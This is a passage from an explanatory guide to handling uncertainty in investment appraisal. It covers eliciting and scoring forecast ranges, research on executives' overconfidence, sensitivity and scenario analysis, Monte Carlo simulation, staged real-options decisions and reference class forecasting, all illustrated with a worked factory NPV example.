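Analysts often ask instead for a low, a most likely and a high figure without saying how likely the low and high figures are. Suppose the head of sales answers 60,000, 100,000 and 140,000, meaning there is a 1-in-10 chance that demand will be below the low figure and the same chance that it will be above the high one. If the analyst enters 60,000 and 140,000 as the limits of a triangular distribution, the model rules out anything below 60,000 and puts the 1-in-10 low at about 78,000. Although neither person has made an arithmetical mistake, the spread in the model is about half what the head of sales meant.

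Stating the probabilities removes the ambiguity, but people's ranges are still too narrow. Haran and colleagues proposed another way of asking, called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). The analyst divides all possible outcomes into bands, and the respondent gives each band a probability so that the total is 100%. For the factory, the head of sales might put 5% on demand below 40,000, 10% on 40,000 to 60,000, 15% on 60,000 to 80,000 and 20% on 80,000 to 100,000, with the same percentages in reverse order above 100,000. Counting up from the lowest band, the total reaches 10% halfway through the second band, so the 10th percentile is 50,000. By the same method, the 90th percentile is 150,000. These are the wider figures that turned the expected NPV negative.

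Haran and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of the temperature in an American city one month ahead. In the first experiment, 103 people answered in all three formats, in random order. In the second, 116 people each used one format.

| Question | Experiment | Stated chance of containing the truth | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 90% range | 1 | 90% | 74% |
| Separate 5th and 95th percentiles | 1 | 90% | 74% |
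| SPIES | 1 | 90% | 88% |
| One 90% range | 2 | 90% | 29% |
| SPIES | 2 | 90% | 74% |

SPIES did better both times, though only about two dozen people gave the direct ranges in the second experiment. The method mainly made the ranges wider and did not bring their middle closer to the truth. Their width depended partly on how many bands the researchers offered and the span of values those bands covered.

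Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the format itself produced the gain, because people who see a row of bands may feel obliged to put something in each, including bands they think impossible. Hu and Simmons therefore asked people for a best guess, such as how many points a football team would score, and had some of them spread probability over bands. Everyone then rated their confidence in the guess on the same measure, and in one study they could also bet on it. Across ten preregistered studies, spreading the probability usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed, though it sometimes had no effect.

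The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns the width of a range and the other concerns confidence in a best guess. A model needs the range, so bands may still be worth using. But the analyst's choice of bands influences the answer, and the sponsor may leave the interview more confident in the project.

Another option is to have somebody else judge the range. Haran and colleagues report earlier findings that people judge other people's 90% ranges to have less than a 90% chance of containing the truth. An analyst could show the head of operations a range of 60,000 to 140,000, without saying whose it is, and ask how likely it is to contain the true figure. Winman, Hansson and Juslin proposed a method in 2004 in which the analyst widens or narrows the range until the judged probability reaches the target. This reduced overconfidence, but people went back to narrow ranges when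 they were next asked for a range in the usual way.

### How narrow finance chiefs' ranges are

The largest body of evidence on executives comes from *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013). Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, the researchers asked American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, what the S&P 500 index of large US companies would return over the next year. They also asked for a low and a high figure, each with a 1-in-10 chance of the return falling beyond it. About 80% of these ranges should have contained the actual return, but only 36% of more than 13,300 did.

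The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. The return fell below the range in 30% of cases and above it in 33%, so over-optimism was not the main problem. When markets were turbulent, the executives lowered the low end of their ranges, but not by enough. In the more volatile half of the quarters, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained the return.

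The 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for this and for the overlap between forecast periods, and the hit rate was still more than five standard errors below 80%. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people they contacted replied, but they found no sign that optimistic or overconfident executives were more likely to reply.

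Finance chiefs appear to learn little from their misses. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts and compared more than 4,600 ranges with the same person's range a year later. Those whose range had missed the return widened the next one by about 2 points, from an average of 12.3, while those whose range had contained it narrowed the next one by about 5.6 points. At 2 points per miss, a finance chief would have needed about 14 misses in a row to match the historical range of 40.6 points. The adjustments also shrank with experience, from 3 points after a first miss to nothing by the ninth, and the executives who began with the worst calibration adjusted least. In the later surveys, from 2011 on, only 24% of ranges contained the return.

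### What market forecasts say about project inputs

Finance chiefs' stock market forecasts could be a poor guide to how managers estimate the inputs of a factory model, because a sales manager knows things about customers that no finance chief knows about next year's stock market. But a finance chief with no special knowledge of the market could have quoted its historical range. Few did, which suggests a habit of stating narrow ranges that executives could easily repeat in their own projects.

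In a 2007 survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked finance chiefs for the return they expected on their companies' investments that year, again with a 1-in-10 low and high. The average answer implied a range of about 14 points. Executives with narrow market ranges also tended to have narrow project ranges, though the relationship was far from exact. In a summary published by CEPR, an economics research network, the three researchers called the market range a good proxy for an executive's miscalibration about company decisions. But they never saw how the projects turned out, and compared the ranges with the volatility of share prices and of companies' returns on capital. The combined return on a year's investments may well vary less than either.

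Companies whose finance chiefs gave narrower ten-year market ranges invested more, though the link was modest. Ranges one standard deviation narrower went with extra annual investment worth 0.6% of assets, compared with average investment of 8.7%. One-year ranges showed no reliable link. Investment also rose after a finance chief with narrow ten-year ranges arrived, but Ben-David and colleagues could not say whether such people cause the spending or join companies that already plan to expand.

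*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) compares managers' sales forecasts with the sales recorded by their payments company. Between 2019 and 2024, 6,594 American firms made 18,060 forecasts of their revenue over the next three months, and were usually paid for accuracy. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of the outcome, and on average the firms overestimated revenue by 16%. From 2020 the firms also gave a lowest and a highest figure, with probabilities, and 39% of outcomes fell outside that range.

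These firms had a median of two employees, and the owner usually made the forecast. Larger firms were more accurate. *Do well managed firms make better forecasts?* (2025), which covers more than 20,000 British firms, reports that better-managed firms forecast their turnover more accurately and know that they do. A company large enough to build a $52m factory would probably forecast three months ahead more accurately than Bloom's firms. But its model covers five years, well beyond the two that Graham's finance chiefs called reliable.

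Stated ranges are informative even though they are too narrow. Bloom and colleagues found that firms with wider ranges later made larger errors, and Gaboury, Utting and Suvankulov (2025), in *Do Firms' Sales Expectations Hit the Mark?*, found the same among Canadian firms forecasting a year ahead. If one product manager gives a range twice as wide as another's, the wider range probably reflects greater uncertainty.

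Expertise helps with the middle of a range more than with its width. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in a paper also titled *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared IT professionals with students. The professionals' ranges were centred closer to the truth but also narrower, so the professionals were about as overconfident as the students. The head of sales is still the right person to ask about demand, but knowing the market does not guarantee a wide enough range.

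### Combining managers who disagree

The heads of sales and operations still differ by 20,000 units in their demand estimates. If they meet before writing anything down, the more senior or more talkative of the two will probably set the figure. It is safer for each to write a range and the reasons for it alone. They can then compare them, since a disagreement often comes from a difference in facts or definitions. The head of operations may have left out export orders, or may know that a competitor is expanding. Each then revises the range in private, and the analyst averages the results.

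None of the studies above tested this sequence, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. In *Why Managers Keep Misreading Future*, a Rice University business school article about a 2025 study of managers' forecasts, Burke does suggest that the structure of the forecasting team may matter more than individual talent.

The way the analyst averages managers' estimates also affects the width of the combined range. Suppose the head of sales gives an 80% range for demand of 90,000 to 110,000 and the head of operations gives 70,000 to 90,000. Averaging the ends produces 80,000 to 100,000, which is no wider than either range, even though the two ranges meet only at 90,000. The analyst can instead average the probabilities the managers give to each level of demand. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the combined 80% range then runs from about 73,000 to 107,000, because the managers' disagreement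 adds uncertainty.

Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. The 18,060 forecasts that Bloom and colleagues collected overshot by 16% on average, and collecting more of the same kind would not have helped. Combining the finance chiefs' forecasts also produces a range that is too narrow. Their one-year ranges implied an average volatility of 5.5%, and their best guesses differed from one another with a standard deviation of 4.7%. Together these give a volatility of about 7%, roughly half the 13.9% that the market had actually shown.

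An average is also misleading when two managers disagree about whether a single event will happen. If demand will be 100,000 unless a competitor builds a plant, and 80,000 if it does, neither manager expects 90,000. The analyst should keep both cases and ask how likely the competitor is to build.

### Scoring past ranges

A company can test its ranges by recording each one with its definition, date and eventual outcome. Forecasts about factories take years to check, so quarterly sales forecasts and supplier quotations are a quicker place to start. The simplest score is the share of ranges that contained the actual value. If ten 80% ranges are well calibrated and independent, there is only about a 3% chance that five or fewer will contain the actual value, so a result that poor is a warning that the ranges are too narrow. Six out of ten would be much weaker evidence. Ten forecasts that all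 missed because of the same recession should count as closer to one miss than ten.

The hit rate has an obvious weakness, because a manager can reach 100% by saying that demand will be between zero and a million. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, also charges for width. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, set it out as follows, where l and u are the low and high ends, y is the outcome and α is the probability left outside the range:

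- If y lies inside the range, the score is u − l.
- If y lies below l, the score is (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y).
- If y lies above u, the score is (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u).

Lower scores are better. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each unit by which the range misses costs as much as ten units of width. Here are the scores of three possible ranges for the factory's demand, in thousands of units:

| Range | Demand is 100 | Demand is 70 | Demand is 50 |
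|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 220 | 420 |
| 60 to 140 | 80 | 80 | 180 |
| 0 to 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The narrow range scores better if demand turns out as expected and much worse if it does not. Over many forecasts, a manager gets the best average score by reporting honest 10th and 90th percentiles. When the forecasts range from a $52m building to a $200 margin, the analyst can apply the formula to logarithms, as Qin and Andriushchenko did, so that large quantities do not dominate the average.

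They used the score to test 11 AI models on 1,000 questions about figures in the news, such as the annual shortfall in the supply of silver. The best model's 90% ranges contained the true figure 79% of the time, and the worst model's 62%. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models gave 95% ranges for population statistics, including labor-market figures, that contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time. Neither test covered a company's own demand or costs, and developers have since released newer models. Finance teams that ask an AI model for a range should record and score it as they would a manager's.

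### What training has achieved

Bloom and colleagues also ran randomized trials to see whether firms could learn to forecast better. In one, owners predicted the next quarter's revenue for up to ten imaginary businesses and saw a suggested answer after each. Their errors on the exercise roughly halved, but their forecasts for their own firms did not improve, and their ranges missed as often as before. In another trial, owners had to state their lowest and highest outcomes before making the main forecast, but this made no difference either.

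Two cheaper measures did slightly better. Having owners first look up their recent revenue, which took about 45 seconds, reduced the share of outcomes outside their ranges from 41% to about 38%. Rewards of up to $400 for accuracy removed most of the average optimism but did not make the ranges more reliable. Neither improvement lasted until the next survey.

The training exercise taught people to predict a single figure, so it is weak evidence about a course in which people state ranges and see them scored. But the finance chiefs learned little from seeing results fall outside their ranges year after year, and the method of Winman and colleagues did not create a lasting habit. Haran and colleagues reported that people gave wider ranges after using SPIES, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this.

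The finance team can instead correct the ranges itself. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used a statistical correction to widen AI models' ranges, which then contained the truth as often as intended. A company can do something similar with its managers' ranges. If errors follow a bell curve, 80% ranges that contain the truth only half the time need to be about 1.9 times as wide. Widening every range by the same factor preserves the useful difference between managers who are more and less sure.

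Suppose the company's past demand ranges have that record. The analyst then widens the range from 60,000–140,000 to 24,000–176,000. With the same three-case shortcut and a construction cost of $52m, the factory's expected NPV falls from +$1.1m to −$5.8m. The result depends on the bell curve and on new forecasts being about as good as old ones. Widening the range leaves its middle at 100,000, so it doesn't correct a forecast that is too high.

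## Running the ranges through the model

A range noted beside an input cell is of little use to the board until the analyst carries it through the formulas to the NPV. The analyst can do this with sensitivity tests, scenario analysis, Monte Carlo simulation or real options, listed here from least to most work. The factory examples below use the sales staff's original demand cases of 60,000, 100,000 and 140,000 units, not the widened range.

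### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity test changes one input, holds the others at their original values and records the new result. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (Grossman, 2008) suggests running this test on every input, with a low and a high value that the analyst chooses by judgement, and plotting the results as a tornado chart. Each input gets a horizontal bar that runs between the NPVs at its low and high values. The bars are ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, and a vertical line marks the original NPV.

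Suppose the managers also give ranges for the factory's working life, margin and fixed costs. The bars then run as follows, from longest to shortest:

| Input | Values tested | NPV at each value | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 3 and 7 years | −$12.2m and +$25.9m | $38.1m |
| Demand | 60,000 and 140,000 units | −$21.7m and +$8.7m | $30.3m |
| Construction cost | $46m and $64m | +$14.7m and −$3.3m | $18.0m |
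| Margin | $170 and $210 | −$2.7m and +$12.4m | $15.2m |
| Fixed costs | $3m and $5m a year | +$12.4m and +$4.9m | $7.6m |

The chart highlights the working life, which nobody had disputed. Spending an hour asking operations how long the machinery will last would probably be more useful than another week on fixed costs. The demand bar lies entirely to the left of the original NPV because of the capacity limit.

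The analyst can also work backwards from an NPV of zero, which Grossman calls backsolving and which can be done with Goal Seek in Excel. The factory breaks even when five years of cash are worth $52m today. That requires $13.7m a year after fixed costs (52 / 3.79), or $17.7m before them. At $200 a unit, the company must sell about 88,600 units a year. The head of sales expects 100,000 and the head of operations 80,000, so the board can focus on whether orders will exceed 88,600.

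The order of the bars means something only if the ranges are comparable. If operations gave the shortest and longest lives it could imagine while sales gave 1-in-10 levels of demand, the working life might top the chart only because the analyst had asked the two departments different questions. A sponsor can also choose narrow ranges for everything. The factory's NPV, for example, stays positive every time when demand, cost, margin and fixed costs are tested at plus or minus 10%. Grossman adds that analysts arguing for a position commonly pick a base case that flatters it. Every bar starts from that base case, so the whole chart shifts with it.

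Even with honest ranges, the bars don't show the effect of changing several inputs together. Weak demand alone gives an NPV of −$21.7m and a $64m building alone gives −$3.3m, but the two together give −$33.7m. Some inputs matter only in combination. Raising demand to 140,000 units leaves the NPV at +$8.7m, and so does raising capacity to 140,000 at no extra cost, but raising both lifts it to +$39.0m. Someone reading the two tests separately would conclude that neither change was worth pursuing.

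Jennings objected that one variable seldom changes without affecting the others, and that careless testing becomes "a number crunching exercise to satisfy stakeholders". She thought that in most cases the technique had real value only for projects that offer little flexibility and will go ahead whatever the tests show. That seems too harsh, because a company that knows its break-even demand before it commits also knows what a market study would have to find out.

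### Describing whole futures

In a scenario analysis, the analyst changes several inputs together to describe one coherent future. For the factory, the managers might describe three:

| Scenario | Demand | Margin | Construction cost | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor opens a plant | 80,000 | $180 | $52m | −$12.6m |
| Recession | 60,000 | $170 | $46m | −$22.5m |
| Building boom | 140,000 | $210 | $64m | +$0.4m |

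Writing down scenarios forces the managers to say how the inputs move together. Building costs and sales both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, when contractors are short of work. Managers can also argue about a recession more easily than about a 10th percentile, and they can make plans for a recession.

The usual version, with a best, a most likely and a worst value for every input, loses this advantage. The factory's NPV is −$51.1m if all five inputs in the tornado chart take their unfavorable values and +$41.6m if they all take their favorable ones. Weak demand has a 25% chance and a $64m building a 30% chance. If the other three bad values each have a 10% chance and all five are independent, the worst case would occur about once in 13,000 such projects. Few boards would learn much from an NPV range of −$51m to +$42m.

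Named scenarios have no probabilities either, unless somebody supplies them. Two of the three scenarios above lose money, so a director may conclude that the chance of a loss is two in three, although the analyst could as easily have written a fourth scenario. Jennings made the same complaint, and added that working through every combination of best, worst and most likely values takes a lot of time. Five inputs with three values each produce 243 combinations.

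Excel's Scenario Manager makes scenarios harder to check. Grossman criticized it for hiding input values in dialog boxes and producing results that do not update when the model changes. A sheet with a visible column of inputs for each scenario and live formulas beneath avoids both problems.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation replaces a handful of chosen cases with thousands of random ones. Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam published the first paper on the method in 1949, and Metropolis named it after the casinos. Applied to an investment model, it has six steps:

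1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input.
2. Set the links between inputs that tend to move together.
3. Draw one value at random for each input from its distribution.
4. Recalculate the model with those values and record the NPV.
5. Repeat the drawing and recalculating several thousand times.
6. Sort the recorded NPVs and read off the average, the percentiles and the share below zero.

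For each run of the factory model, Excel's RAND function can supply two random numbers between 0 and 1, the first for demand and the second for construction cost. A demand number below 0.25 means 60,000 units, one from 0.25 to 0.75 means 100,000, and a higher one means 140,000. A cost number below 0.20 means $46m, one from 0.20 to 0.70 means $52m, and a higher one means $64m. If the numbers in the first run are 0.58 and 0.34, demand is 100,000 units, the building costs $52m and the NPV is +$8.7m. If they are 0.13 and 0.81 in the second, demand is 60,000 units, the building costs $64m and the NPV is −$33.7m.

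Across 10,000 runs, the 10th percentile is −$21.7m, the median is +$8.7m and the 90th percentile is +$14.7m. The average is about −$1.3m. The median matches the result of the original single-figure model and is about $10m above the average, so a sponsor who reported only the median would mislead the board even though the figure is accurate.

If a model has two inputs with three values each, an analyst can list every combination by hand, so a simulation is not strictly necessary. Seven such inputs have 2,187 combinations, and an input that can take any value within its range has infinitely many possible values. Simulation makes these cases manageable by drawing input values at random.

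*Decision support framework for mitigating failure demand in healthcare* (2026), which uses simulation on an NPV model, recommends recording each run's inputs as well as its result. The analyst can then examine the runs that lost money. In the factory's case, if demand and cost are independent, about 63% of the losing runs have a $64m building and about 53% have weak demand. Losses are much larger when demand is weak.

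#### From Hertz to present practice

David Hertz brought the idea to business readers in 1964, the year after he joined the consulting firm McKinsey, with an article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He argued that companies should build probability distributions into their investment decisions, according to the *Brief Biography* from INFORMS, a professional society for operations researchers. Other publications have since cited the article more than a thousand times.

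The forestry economists Engelhard and Anderson (1983) later set out the method step by step in *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments*. They valued a hypothetical pine plantation, felled 30 years after planting. They set the ranges for planting, site preparation and yearly management costs with help from professional foresters, and took timber growth and prices from regional data. The first set of random draws gave a return of about 6% a year, and they repeated the process 10,000 times.

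The most likely values gave a return of 5.1%. In the simulation, the plantation earned at least that much in 42.7% of runs. It had an even chance of earning at least 4.9% and a two-in-three chance of earning at least 4.3%, so for most of the range the single figure was only slightly too high. The larger difference was the 503 runs with a negative return, which came from a 5% chance of losing the plantation to a catastrophe or a change of land use. Engelhard and Anderson observed that conventional analyses rarely include unlikely costs. A model of most likely values would leave out this loss because 95% of plantations survive.

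The average result can fall well below the single-figure estimate. *Making better decisions about the risks of capital projects* (Pergler and Rasmussen, 2014) describes the template a Middle Eastern oil company uses to present its projects. The example proposal had a baseline NPV of $428m, but the expected NPV fell to $284m once the analysis allowed for overruns, delay and the oil price. The project had only a 25% chance of matching its baseline but a 92% chance of breaking even, so the company had good reason to continue and to work on the overruns early. Pergler and Rasmussen were McKinsey consultants who advised on such decisions. They offered the example as an illustration and gave no evidence that companies using the template chose better projects.

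In other cases the average hardly changes. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran's teaching example on a Disney theme park had a base-case NPV of $3.29bn and a simulated average of $3.40bn. The simulation was useful because it gave the range of outcomes, from a loss of $1bn to a gain of $8.5bn, with a 12% chance of a negative NPV.

Simulation software can also rank inputs by how much of the variation in the result they account for. This improves on the tornado chart because all the inputs vary at once. Clark, Reed and Stephan (2010), in *Using Monte Carlo Simulation for a Capital Budgeting Project*, applied this method to a real decision by a group of university physicians to buy an MRI scanner. With every input at its most likely value, the NPV was $87,134 on about $1.5m of equipment. Clark and colleagues then put ranges on nine inputs and ran 100,000 draws, which gave a 72.3% chance of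 a positive NPV. The number of scans a day in the first year accounted for 72% of the variation and the growth in scans for 20%. Cost increases and the scanner's resale value accounted for little of it, so the physicians could leave those as single figures and concentrate on estimating, or raising, the number of patients.

### Links between inputs

The second step of the algorithm is the easiest to skip, since a simulation runs perfectly well with every input drawn separately. For the factory, that means treating demand and construction cost as independent. The chance of a loss is then 25% for weak demand, whatever the building costs, plus the chance that adequate demand coincides with a $64m building:

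Chance of a loss = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 47.5%

Chance of the worst case = 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%

But a jump in material prices could raise construction costs and hurt the company's customers, so that weak demand occurs only when the building is expensive. In a recession, though, weak demand would come when contractors were cheap. The table compares the three assumptions. Every column uses the managers' probabilities for demand and for cost.

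| Demand and construction cost | NPV | Independent | Weak demand only with a $64m building | Weak demand only with a cheaper building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate, $46m | +$14.7m | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| Adequate, $52m | +$8.7m | 37.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Adequate, $64m | −$3.3m | 22.5% | 5% | 30% |
| Weak, $46m | −$15.7m | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Weak, $52m | −$21.7m | 12.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Weak, $64m | −$33.7m | 7.5% | 25% | 0% |
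| **Chance of a loss** | | 47.5% | 30% | 55% |
| **Average NPV** | | −$1.3m | −$1.3m | −$1.3m |

When high construction costs and weak demand tend to occur together, the chance of a loss falls to 30%, because the two problems more often affect the same project. But the chance of losing $33.7m rises from 7.5% to 25%. When weak demand tends to coincide with cheap construction, the company loses money more often but never more than $21.7m. The average is the same in all three cases. A company that could survive a $22m loss but not a $34m one needs to know which column applies, and it can't learn that from the average or the chance of a loss.

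The MRI example gives a similar result. Clark and colleagues considered what would happen if a busy first year attracted a competitor and so reduced later growth. With a correlation of −0.70 between first-year scans and growth, the chance of a positive NPV fell slightly, from 47.8% to 43% (these figures use a lower worst case for growth than the first run did). The chances of a very large gain or loss fell much more. Growth in the fees that insurers pay accounted for 27% of the variation, up from 3.3%.

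Few managers can say whether a correlation is −0.70 or −0.40. An analyst can instead ask about the link with questions like those used for the ranges, such as "If the contractors quoted $64m, would you still give weak demand a 25% chance?" If the answer is no, the simulation can draw the cost first and then use demand probabilities that depend on it. Alternatively, it can draw a common cause, such as a recession, that determines both inputs. Either way, the assumption is stated in words that other managers can challenge.

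### How far to trust the results

Critics of simulation often complain that analysts invent the distributions. Engelhard and Anderson conceded much of this. Their timber prices were guesses about a market 30 years away, so the resulting curve was subjective too, and they thought their regional data exaggerated the risk to a single firm. Marshall reported in *Techniques for Treating Uncertainty and Risk in the Economic Evaluation of Building Investments* (1988) that analysts often avoided such methods because they lacked data, but he argued that accounting for uncertainty helps more when the data are poor.

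The reply is right that an analyst who enters 100,000 has also made a subjective judgement about probability, one that gives every other level of demand no chance. But a poor guess at a distribution can still change the result. The factory's average NPV is −$1.3m if the chance of weak demand is 25%, +$0.2m if it is 20% and −$2.8m if it is 30%. The sign of the average therefore depends on whether the sales staff meant one chance in four or one in five, and the analyst should report this.

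That dependence is also the best reason not to quote a simulated result to several digits. If demand and cost are independent, the factory's NPV has a standard deviation of about $14.7m, so the sampling error in the average after 10,000 runs is 14.7 / √10,000, or about $0.15m. Changing one probability by five percentage points moves the average by $1.5m, ten times as much. A million runs would shrink the sampling error further but wouldn't make the probabilities more accurate. A 47.5% chance of a loss can therefore be fairly summarized as "roughly an even chance."

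Running more draws can also mislead, because it narrows the confidence interval around the average but not the spread of single outcomes. *Modeling Uncertainty and Risk in Investment Appraisal Decisions* (Kalantzopoulos, Hatzigeorgiou and Spyridis, 2008) reviews work by Coates and Kuhl, who pointed out that a company usually gets only one chance to make a given investment. The company will experience a single outcome, so the board should see the spread of possible outcomes.

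Leaving inputs as single figures can also make the curve too narrow. In one of Coates and Kuhl's examples, the yearly cash flows were already uncertain. Letting the interest rate and the project's life vary as well raised the chance of a negative NPV up to tenfold, even where the average barely changed. The factory simulation has so far held the working life at five years. If three and seven years are equally likely, the chance of a loss rises from 47.5% to 62.5% and the worst outcome falls from −$33.7m to −$44.1m. A tornado chart drawn beforehand would have shown the analyst that the working life needed a range.

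#### Biased inputs and the discount rate

Simulation does not remove bias from the inputs. If the factory's sponsor persuades the sales staff to put weak demand at 80,000 units instead of 60,000, the average NPV rises to +$2.5m and the worst outcome improves to −$18.5m, yet the results look just as thorough. Clark and colleagues tested the same effect on the scanner by lowering the worst case for yearly growth in scans to 5%, from the 15% given by the scanner's champions. The most likely growth stayed at 20%, but the average NPV fell from about $87,600 to −$8,100 and the chance of a positive NPV from 72.3% to 47.8%.

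They argued that simulation can expose such optimism, because a project with high returns and a 99% chance of success is too good to be true. That check would catch only the most obvious cases. The scanner's original 72.3% looked reasonable, yet one optimistic figure was enough to produce it. Simulation does provide a list of explicit ranges and a quick way to see how much each one helps the sponsor's case. The oil company that Pergler and Rasmussen described also had its central planning and risk departments set the key assumptions and challenge the risks that project teams identified.

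Finance specialists point out that a discount rate normally includes a reward for risk, so a company that uses such a rate and also rejects projects with a wide spread may count the same risk twice. Pergler and Rasmussen acknowledged this and answered that simplicity and transparency matter more in practice, though they noted that companies usually adjust the cost of capital for double counting when they rank projects. The danger is greatest where a company adds a margin to its hurdle rate for uncertainty. At 15% instead of 10%, the factory's average NPV is −$7.5m before the board considers the spread. A board that sees the range of outcomes has less need for that margin. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Approaches in Valuation* also argues for showing the outcomes, because putting all the risk into one adjusted number requires assumptions about risk that are often unrealistic.

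The spread of a project's results can also overstate the risk to the whole company. Pergler and Rasmussen described an energy company that found the risks of its oil production and its refining and sales businesses were largely diversified, so combining the two gave a better balance of risk and return than either alone. The factory's weak-demand case would matter less to a company that also sold something its customers bought in bad times.

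### Building in stages

Sensitivity tests, scenarios and simulations normally assume that the company decides once and keeps to that decision. A real options approach also values the company's right to change course when it learns more. According to Jennings, oil and gas explorers and drug companies have long used the approach because they often make large decisions that they can take in steps. The right has value only if the company can wait and expects to learn something in the meantime.

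Jennings illustrated the difference with the multinational that had to plan a three-year restructuring of its sites. The board was uneasy about choosing between the finance team's three scenarios and asked consultants for a better model. The consultants brought in senior executives, including the chief executive, to define the problem, gathered far more data, and ran simulations and sensitivity tests on a wider set of scenarios. Jennings considered this a clear improvement, but the results remained inconclusive, and the consultants still treated the restructuring as a single decision.

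The company could decide in stages. Moving certain operations had caused serious losses of production in the past, and after the first relocation the managers would have known much more about the next. Jennings therefore favored valuing the best and worst outcomes on current estimates, taking the first step and revising the rest of the plan as the company learned. She gave no figures for any of the three approaches and did not report how the restructuring turned out, so the case gives a reason to stage a decision but no measure of the gain.

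The factory makes it possible to put a number on the gain. Suppose the company can spend $3m on a market test that reveals demand before construction begins, and ignore for the moment any delay. The analyst works backwards from the decision the company would face after the test, using the average construction cost of $54.4m:

- **If demand is weak (25%)**, building would give 30.3 − 54.4 = −$24.1m on average, so the company stops and gets 0.
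- **If demand is adequate (75%)**, building gives 60.65 − 54.4 = +$6.25m on average, so the company builds.
- **Before the test**, the expected NPV is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 6.25 − 3 ≈ +$1.7m.

Building at once has an expected NPV of −$1.3m, and staging raises it by $3m to $1.7m. But the company could also drop the project and get nothing, so the gain from the test is only $1.7m. The most it should pay for the test is $4.7m. The earlier limit of $5.4m assumed the building would cost $52m, and the factory is worth less at the higher average cost.

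The staged plan still loses money 47.5% of the time, as often as building at once. In 25% of cases the company pays for the test and stops, and in another 22.5% it builds and pays $64m. But the largest loss falls from $33.7m to $6.3m. If weak demand occurs only when the building costs $64m, stopping after a weak test also avoids most of the expensive buildings, and the plan's expected NPV rises to +$4.1m.

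These results assume a perfect test. If the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever kind of demand is coming, the expected NPV falls to +$0.6m, and below about 84% accuracy the test is not worth $3m. Delaying construction and everything after it by a year would reduce the original +$1.7m to +$1.3m, before counting any customers lost to a competitor.

Jennings saw the main drawbacks as complexity and the difficulty managers have in identifying, creating and exercising options. The method has also turned a factory with a negative NPV into one with a positive NPV, so a sponsor could use it to justify a weak project. The calculation is sound only if the company would really stop when test demand was too low. If the managers would build the factory whatever the result, the $3m spent on the test would be wasted and the expected NPV would be −$4.3m. The proposal should therefore state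 in advance the level of demand at which the company will stop, and who will make that decision.

Although the staged plan has a positive NPV, outsourcing at $20 a unit has a higher expected NPV of $7.6m. Outsourcing would earn $4.5m if the test predicted weak demand, $7.6m with demand of 100,000 units (against an average of $6.25m for the factory), and $10.6m with demand of 140,000. Since outsourcing earns more on average than the factory at every level of demand, no test result would change the decision, and the company should not pay for the test.

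## Correcting optimism with the record of similar projects

Sensitivity tests, simulations and staged plans all start from figures from the company's own staff, so they carry over any optimism in those figures. To check whether engineering's $52m is too low, the analyst needs evidence from outside the project, and the most useful is usually what similar projects actually cost and earned.

### Why detailed plans run over

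In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time and cost of a task even when they know that most similar tasks have overrun. Kahneman and Tversky blamed the "inside view", in which planners reason from the details of their own project and neglect how comparable projects turned out.

An engineer who takes the inside view of the factory prices the foundations, steelwork and machinery, adds an allowance for the problems that come to mind, and leaves out the others because each seems unlikely. But if there are 20 such problems, each with an independent 5% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The total can therefore be too low even if the engineer is right that each omitted problem is unlikely.

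McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* describes the first estimate as an anchor from which managers never adjust far enough in later estimates. For the largest and most complex investments, the typical initial estimate is less than half the final cost. Executives add contingency funds, but these are usually much smaller than the overruns.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, recommended an outside view to executives in 2003. The forecaster sets aside the details of the project, looks at how a class of comparable projects turned out, and places the new one within that distribution, as Park (2021) explains in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. According to Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 61 papers in *Reference class forecasting*, the original psychological evidence came from a few laboratory experiments. The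 planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later applied the idea to large datasets on public projects.

### What happened to past projects

The UK Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) has one of the largest collections of results. The department commissioned it from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's. The consultants compared each project's final cost with the estimate at the decision to build, after removing general inflation and any contingency.

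| Type of project | Projects | Share that overran | Median overrun | Mean overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 7 in 10 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 8 in 10 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 7 in 10 | 20% | 28% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 7 in 10 | 13% | 44% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 4 in 10 | 0% | 42% | 50% |

The means leave out the lowest and highest 5% of results, but the mean for buildings is still more than three times the median. Half of the buildings overran by 13% or less, but one in five overran by more than 84%.

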